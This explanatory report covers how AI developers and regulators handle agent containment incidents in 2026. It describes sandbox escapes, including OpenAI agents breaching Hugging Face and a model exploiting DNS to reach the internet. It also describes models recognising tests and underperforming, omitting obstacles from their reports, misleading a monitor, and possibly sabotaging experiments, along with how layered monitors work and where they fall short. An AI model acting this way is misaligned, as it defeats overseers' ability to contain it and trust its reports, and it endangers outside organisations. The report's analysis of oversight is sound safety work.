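Anthropic and AISI have both moved towards containment, with exceptions. Under Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, cyber evaluations run by default in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and someone must verify this before each evaluation. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic works with the outside evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope. AISI announced in August that it would require staff to justify internet access each time, monitor evaluations as they ran, and check that every task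 had a permitted solution. It also began auditing past evaluations. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI later decided to run future evaluations without internet access, which would be stricter than the August policy.

Even a well-engineered contained test can't show directly how a model would behave towards real people. In Anthropic's simulated version of a test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, and they were right. They might behave better towards real people, or they might wrongly conclude that a real environment is simulated, as Mythos 5 did. Finding out directly would expose real people to the risk.

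### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives advice on handling such incidents. It uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because, as ExecutiveGov explains, an executive order told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The advice covers AI agents in general, but is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

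The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

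OpenAI's case fits the definition easily, since the agents broke through explicit controls. The other two fit only because the definition includes the word "implicit". Anthropic had told its models to attack and had not listed any forbidden systems, and AISI had allowed its agents onto the internet. Yet neither had asked for an attack on a real company or an open-source project, and a test has implied limits even when nobody writes them down. A narrower definition would have let a tester avoid reporting an incident because it had given vague instructions.

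National Law Review summarises the ten practices, which fall into five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Give agents only the access they need; hold drills; assess the risk before starting a run |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Watch the model, its software, the host computer and the network; keep agents away from the logs |
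| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence<br>6. Stopping undesired activity | Preserve weights and logs; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before restarting | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Sharing information publicly | Tell organisations whose systems the agent exploited, even if they were not its final target |

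Practice 7 applies directly to OpenAI's restart on 7 July. The company had repaired the damage, but its incident leaders did not understand that agents were communicating with each other. The agencies also warn that recovery from an incident in training should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. This was a concern at OpenAI, which had trained its prototype while agents were already using the first message board. Under practice 5, investigators should cross-check their findings with models from a different family, which might help when a model's reasoning is persuasive but wrong.

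The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That would give the practices some force without a new law, though mainly after something had gone wrong.

The Mitiga executive mainly objects that the agencies wrote for the organisations running the agents and gave no guidance to those that might be attacked. None of the outside victims he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time. This criticism is only partly fair, because practice 8 covers notifying victims. But a tester can't notify anyone about a breach it hasn't noticed, and a company that keeps independent logs has a better chance of finding it. He also criticises the agencies for excluding actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions, and for not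 recommending monitoring of the accounts and credentials that agents use.

NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response and may add a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at the workshop behind the plan warned that an agent's failure may unfold faster than people can respond.

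## Reviews from training to release: OpenAI's process

OpenAI changed how it trains, tests and releases models after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and it described the new process on 18 November. The company divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Reviewers consider tests of the model and its safeguards, and decide whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it has access to.

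### What happens at each stage

OpenAI relies on different protections as a model gains access to more people and systems. These include alignment, which means training a model to act as its developer intends, and system-level controls, which are limits in the software around the model.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Protections that carry most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, inside sandboxes | Sandboxing and monitoring |
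| Internal deployment | OpenAI's staff, for practical work | Alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment and system-level controls |

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet know how far it can trust a model, so it mainly restricts what the model can reach. Frontier models now train without live internet access. A sandbox limits the model's privileges, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and an outer barrier cuts the whole cluster of machines off from the internet. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to get online, escape, or contact agents they aren't supposed to contact.

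A barrier that holds against today's strongest model may still fail against the one in training. OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September, partly address this problem. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend testing the barriers by having saved copies of the model from the same training run attack them, after analysing whether this is safe.

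Researchers also test the model's alignment and its monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. OpenAI has good reason to track monitorability separately, because a model could become harder to monitor while its alignment scores stay the same.

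In internal deployment, staff can give the model access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and the company's infrastructure. A strict sandbox would prevent much of the work that relies on this access, so OpenAI monitors in real time for attempts to get around security restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations.

Before OpenAI expanded internal use of GPT-6.2 in Codex, its coding tool, it evaluated the models' behaviour and strengthened the isolation of its research systems. It also built a central off switch for research work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the switch can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It covers every research task that runs a model, so individual teams don't have to build their own, and if the switch itself fails, the models stop. The 35 seconds don't include the time staff take to decide, so a faster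 switch would not have helped in June, when staff let the ExploitGym agents continue after an alarm.

Internal use is becoming riskier as models do more of the research. Transformer points out that a model could subtly sabotage its developer's experiments, for example by changing a few numbers or hiding inconvenient results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, as quoted by Mowshowitz, similarly describes how a model could alter evaluation code or give researchers misleading accounts of their experiments. Reviewers of a later model would then rely on corrupted evidence. The September guidelines recommend tracking everything a misaligned model has contributed to, such as training data or grades for other models, so that staff can undo the effects.

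Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises interviews by the news site Axios with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that the companies' next models were harder to control in internal tests and that some might never be released to the public.

When OpenAI releases a model, the system card shows what evidence the company collected. The card for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, covers jailbreaks, hidden instructions, health advice, hallucination, alignment, monitorability and dangerous capabilities. Some of the alignment tests closely resemble the July incident. One checks whether the model declines to exploit a planted weakness while it works on difficult ExploitGym problems, and another checks whether it responds to messages from outside agents. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and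 the UK's AISI also tested the model's alignment.

### Who reviews the evidence

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own safety leaders, has the main advisory role. Under the company's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, it reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then recommends approval, further tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a safety committee of the board oversees the decision.

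The November account still includes both bodies but is vague about when they get involved, saying only that the group "may" review the company's conclusions. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". An outsider can't tell from this wording which decisions must go to the committee and which a research team can make by itself.

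OpenAI's September guidelines are firmer about reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review a written safety case before a training run, and each should be able to veto it. Managers in charge of training would be accountable, including in their performance reviews, for the safety case and the response to any incident.

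A veto gives a worried safety chief more power than a recommendation that leadership can reject. Still, all of these reviewers work for a company that wants to finish the model. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, and OpenAI has begun to implement them but expects to keep revising them.

### The Preparedness Framework's thresholds

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the April 2025 revision, which tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either sudden or irreversible.

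Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model could create new ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reproduces the definitions for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes a bottleneck for attackers, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

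Every High model needs safeguards before release, and a model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Critical models need safeguards even during development. The 2025 version did not yet specify those safeguards, and it required OpenAI to halt further development until they were specified.

The framework therefore already covered development, but only for models with extreme capabilities. The newer process requires a review at every stage. It also gives more weight to how a model behaves, which was a minor part of the 2025 document. OpenAI had classed long-range autonomy, sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards separately as "research categories", for which it was still developing tests. A model can behave worse than its predecessor while staying at the same capability level, and a capability threshold can't detect that.

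### Three versions of Astra

OpenAI's decisions about Astra show both parts of the process. On 7 August 2026, the company concluded that the model might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It acted before it was certain, as it had in 2025 when its models began to show advanced skills in biology. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release.

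Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the pause was partial as of 18 August. Some of Astra's training and testing met the new standards and continued, while a significant number of tasks waited for staff to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because stopping safety research too would have delayed the evidence needed to end the pause.

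OpenAI later confirmed the Critical rating and released GPT-6 Astra with added safeguards. In late September the company held back the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The decision is good evidence that a poor alignment result can stop a release, especially as OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic at the time.

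GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, with mixed results. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work and was initially less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI responded to the jailbreak results by adjusting which requests the model refuses, and it is still investigating the omissions.

The omissions are awkward because OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly over how honestly it reported to users. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been much better than the rejected version but still worse than GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI's explanations don't give the passing score, so outsiders can't check that the company applied the same standard to GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

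Similar scores may also hide a decline. Mowshowitz argues that equal results mean OpenAI is doing worse, because GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests. The September guidelines recommend setting a level of test recognition that would block a training run. OpenAI has not announced such a limit for releases, though it would be just as useful there.

The capability results were easier to interpret, though not entirely consistent. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports a test with recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and V8, the engine that runs its web code. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The security firm Irregular found that the model could exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems but could not break into a fully protected target. OpenAI still classified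 the model as Critical, although 15 of the hardest challenges remained unsolved.

OpenAI made the default restrictions stricter to offset the added skill. It acknowledges that these restrictions block some legitimate security research, and that GPT-6.2 Astra is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber work. Only a small, separately approved group gets a version that refuses fewer requests.

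The reviewers had conflicting evidence on biology. OpenAI's tests found little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio found some gains and some declines. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed, although the evaluators may also have disagreed because they used different tasks. OpenAI kept its High rating and has begun to prepare for a model that reaches Critical.

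GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for self-improvement. The tests behind that rating included finding out why real OpenAI experiments had failed and reducing the training time of a small language model. These skills matter most inside OpenAI, where the model can work on its own successors.

### Monitoring during training and internal use

OpenAI's monitors now cover every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as all Codex use by OpenAI staff. They had not covered the cyber evaluations behind the July breach. The monitoring system, which OpenAI described on 29 October, has four layers, and each examines fewer cases in more depth than the one before.

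- Activation probes, which are small programs that look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of many false alarms.
- An AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and use of tools.
- An AI investigator that can read the agent's whole history and run code to check what happened.
- For sensitive work, an automated comparison of the transcript with network logs and other records before the system alerts a person.

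The probes may miss new kinds of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass as harmless. If the probes missed 20 separate cases of a new problem, the sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that frontier training runs and internal Codex use skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. The reviewer checks them after each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to save space.

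OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule might have changed the outcome in June. Under the September guidelines, a run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

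OpenAI's estimate that monitoring increases computing use by roughly 20% applies only to the models it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its total computing it monitors. If it monitored half, for example, monitoring would add about 10% to the computing power needed to run all its models.

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. On those figures, staff would have had ample time to intervene.

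A real escape on 20 September is better evidence than OpenAI's replay of an incident it had already studied. A research model in training exploited a fault in the set-up of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited internet access. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

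The monitors worked that time, but the barrier they backed up had failed only weeks after OpenAI strengthened it. One success also doesn't show how often the monitors work, since an escape they missed might not be reported publicly. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside reviewers found gaps in the system's coverage.

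### Why most alarms are false

Monitors of training and internal use have the same problem as classifiers that screen public conversations: when dangerous behaviour is rare, most alarms are false. Let *r* be the share of runs that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous runs that the monitor flags, and *f* the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. Then

share of alarms that are real = *sr* / (*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

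Suppose that 10 of every million agent runs are dangerous, and a monitor flags 95% of those and 0.5% of the harmless ones. In a million runs, it would catch 9.5 dangerous ones on average and flag about 5,000 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 530 would be real. If staff spent 30 minutes on each alarm, they would need about 2,500 hours.

Further checks can reduce the number considerably. Suppose each one keeps 95% of the real alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones.

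| | Dangerous runs still flagged | Harmless runs still flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| After two checks | 9.0 | 50 | 15% |
| After three checks | 8.6 | 0.5 | 94% |

But each check also dismisses some real cases. After three checks, the system misses an average of 1.4 out of 10 dangerous runs, compared with 0.5 after one.

The calculation assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes. Two AI reviewers that read the same reasoning may both accept the same bad excuse, as one of Anthropic's monitors did with Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated. OpenAI's comparison with network logs is valuable because the logs don't depend on the model's account of what it did.

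The attention an alarm deserves also depends on the work being monitored. In ordinary coding, serious misbehaviour seems rare. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 runs, or at most one in 20,000, triggered a moderate alert, and many of those came from deliberate tests. None triggered the most severe alert.

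On difficult hacking tasks, by contrast, if one run in 100 were dangerous, 66% of the alarms from the first check in the example would be real, even with the same monitor. Staff who have learned from coding work that alarms are usually false could therefore greatly underestimate the chance that an alarm from a cyber evaluation is real.

### Safety cases

A monitor's record is one piece of evidence that a company can use in a safety case. The writer of a safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Before a training run, the main claim might be that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. It could depend on three others:

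- The model cannot reach the internet. Evidence would come from attacks on the sandbox.
- If it does get out, staff will notice and stop it in time. Evidence would come from replays and real alerts.
- It is unlikely to attack anyone. Evidence would come from alignment tests.

This structure helps reviewers see what depends on what. The September escape disproved the claim about internet access but supported the one about staff noticing. If a model recognises tests, alignment tests provide weaker evidence, so reviewers have to rely more on the other two claims.

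Companies in other dangerous industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them for decisions to develop a model as well as to deploy it, and noted that they could also inform decisions about internal use. In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* drew a comparison with aircraft engines and also argued that safety cases should cover all of development. By the time a company writes a case for launch, it has already chosen the training data, run the model in its own systems and perhaps given it internet access.

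An early safety case concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test its behaviour. The case for starting a training run therefore has to rely mainly on containment and monitoring, and developers can add evidence about the model as training continues. OpenAI's process follows the same order, relying most on sandboxes at the start and on alignment later.

In its September guidelines, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It attributes the difficulty to the new and complex behaviour that emerges at each level of capability. An engine maker can learn a great deal from earlier engines, but evidence about one AI model may not apply to a more capable one. For now, safety cases are more useful for exposing weak assumptions than for proving that a model is safe.

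### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and shared standards

Anthropic's approach is similar in scope to OpenAI's. According to Exame, Anthropic holds that risk management begins in training and covers internal use, because keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk. As OpenAI did with Astra, it has also applied a threshold before it was sure a model had reached it. Anthropic recently delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any safety incident.

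Google DeepMind also uses safety cases. In its framework, as quoted by the marketing agency Winsome Marketing, the company promises "safety case reviews prior to external launches" when a model reaches a capability threshold, which it calls a critical capability level. OpenAI's guidelines call for a safety case earlier, before a reinforcement learning run begins.

Companies' written safety frameworks leave out a lot. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave them a median score of 18%. The study graded companies' promises, which can differ from their practices. OpenAI's new monitoring, for instance, goes well beyond its April 2025 framework. But when a practice becomes expensive, a company can drop it more easily if it never promised to keep it.

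Competition makes that more likely. According to METR, company policies commonly include conditions for halting development, but a company that halts alone may lose ground to rivals that continue. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment. It would also have to determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

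On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed shared limits for AI developers. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that every developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, they would need reliable monitoring. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common rules.

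OpenAI proposes measuring capability by perplexity combined with other tests. Perplexity is available early in training, so it suits a limit that should apply before a model is finished. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from internal code. OpenAI also left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have.

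## When the law requires testing: the EU code and California's SB 53

OpenAI's proposal did not settle the role of governments, but the European Union and California already regulate how frontier developers manage risk. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, while California mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report the results. In both places, most of the fixed deadlines depend on a model's release, but the breaches of 2026 happened during tests.

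### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm on a large scale. Developers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests. They must also reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations.

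The Act doesn't explain in detail how or when to run the tests, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test. The code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show they comply with the Act in other ways.

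Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta didn't sign. Meta must still obey the Act and find its own way to prove that it does.

### What the code requires at each stage

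Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company first writes a framework for assessing and reducing risks. During development, it runs "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points it chooses in advance. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training compute, or an expansion of the model's user access or tools. These evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the code's full standards, but the company may have to test more thoroughly depending on the results. A company could choose very few trigger points, but it has to justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

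The company carries out a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company evaluates the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the model with risk tiers defined by capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. The company must also leave a safety margin in case, for example, testers failed to draw out the model's full ability.

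If the risks are unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. However, the company sets the criteria and makes the decision without needing the AI Office's approval. The code also asks for someone to check the company's risk management and report to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that the company may decide who does this, so it need not hire an outside auditor.

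The AI Office learns the results from a model report, due by the time the model reaches the market. The report must justify the decision to proceed and state what would undermine that justification. It also includes all relevant evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five samples are too few to verify a score, but the AI Office can ask for more. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later.

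After release, the company monitors the model and gives some outside evaluators free access to it. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if something undermines the original justification. If a deliberate change to the model would undermine it, the company must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 might not have triggered this requirement, because a developer could argue that flattery has little to do with systemic risk.

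Deadlines for the first report of a serious incident depend on the harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company then updates its report at least every four weeks and submits a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

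The reporting period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its models on 20 July, a week after the break-in, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January breach, and its five days would have started only then. Companies that monitor poorly therefore have longer after an incident before they must report it.

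### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, order corrections, have a model withdrawn from the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August, and Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying they covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

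Assessing the answers takes expertise, and the AI Office has few experts. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. The experts who led the chapter's drafting had recommended 100 people for the safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute, which has recruited from the leading developers by paying unusually well and hiring quickly.

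The office's workload may also grow faster than its staff. The drafters assumed the code's safety duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or replace it with one that covers only the most advanced models.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

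SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The enacted law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the framework must explain how the company assesses risks, secures unreleased models and governs their internal use. The company must also review the framework at least once a year (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

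When a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one, it must publish a transparency report. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved.

*SB 53* requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

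Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. They must alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. By comparison, the EU's 3% would come to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual sales.

SB 53 doesn't require any particular test, set how often a company must test, or define a passing score. A company must describe in its framework how it approaches each subject, and then follow that description. Skipping a cyber evaluation breaks the law if the company promised one before every release, but not if it never promised one. A company that made no such promise could truthfully state in its transparency report that no outsider tested the model.

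This still changes companies' incentives, because they must publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. But SB 53 also encourages vague promises, which are easier to keep. EU regulators have a stronger legal basis for requiring tests, since the AI Act itself requires evaluations.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends California's approach as a response to a dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices and gives the government evidence for later laws. This is a good reason to start with disclosure, although the evidence will be limited if companies choose easy tests. The report concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents.

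### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, largely follows SB 53 after late amendments. It differs mainly in enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It takes effect in January 2027.

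*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) finds that the RAISE Act, SB 53 and the EU code all address developers' internal use of their models. It proposes a single report that would satisfy all three. According to Huxiu, a similar law in Illinois explicitly covers developing a model as well as deploying it.

### A model used internally for six weeks

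Maheshwari and colleagues note that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU code does the same with a new model. Staff start using it at the beginning of week 1, and the company releases it in the EU and California at the beginning of week 7.

| When | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, before week 1 | Lighter evaluations at the chosen trigger points; notice to the Commission that the model passes the Act's threshold | A published framework is already in force |
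| Week 1 | Another lighter evaluation, if the company made staff access a trigger point | Any test that the framework promises before internal use |
| Weeks 2–6 | Framework final by the end of week 4; full risk assessment done by the end of week 6 | Summary of internal-use risk, if one falls due |
| Week 7 | Model report, or an interim one with the full report about three weeks later | Transparency report |
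| After release | Monitoring; updated model report within six months | Further summaries of internal-use risk |

California's quarterly summary may come too late to affect the six-week internal period. If summaries are due every 13 weeks and the six weeks begin at a random point in that cycle, there is a 6/13 chance (about 46%) that one is due before release. In the EU, the AI Office should already have the company's framework, but the company need not send test results until release. So it is quite possible that neither regulator will see any test results during the six weeks, even if the company meets every deadline.

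Maheshwari and colleagues would close this gap by having the developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In this example, the report would be due in week 1.

Suppose that in week 3 the model breaks into another company's server during a test, and its developer notices the same day. The EU code clearly lists cyberattacks and allows five days for a report, but the Act behind it may not apply until week 7. California's SB 53 clearly covers internal use. It allows 15 days, but requires a report only if the event counts as a critical safety incident. Most categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it excludes tests designed to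 provoke such behaviour. A break-in that hurts nobody might not qualify.

### The dispute over the research exemption

The Commission now has to take a position on that question. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their breaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Constantin reports that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

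On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Its questions had included whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations.

Lawyers who doubt the Act's reach have a strong argument from its wording. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI's research prototype, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, seems to fall under both exclusions. Huxiu calls this a structural gap because lawmakers wrote the rules with finished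 products in mind.

One of the Commission's possible replies, according to Bloomberg's sources, is to treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, and under the code, providers should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. This argument is weaker for a model that never reaches the market, because the code can only explain the Act's duties, not extend them.

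Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines a second route, for models used by a company's own staff. Under the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Developers usually connect an internal model to tools, which makes it part of a system. If staff in the EU then use the system for their work, the Act could apply long before any public release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house.

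Pistillo also sets out the difficulties with this reading. The same recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The argument also applies less well to a sandboxed model that nobody uses for practical work than to a coding assistant used by staff.

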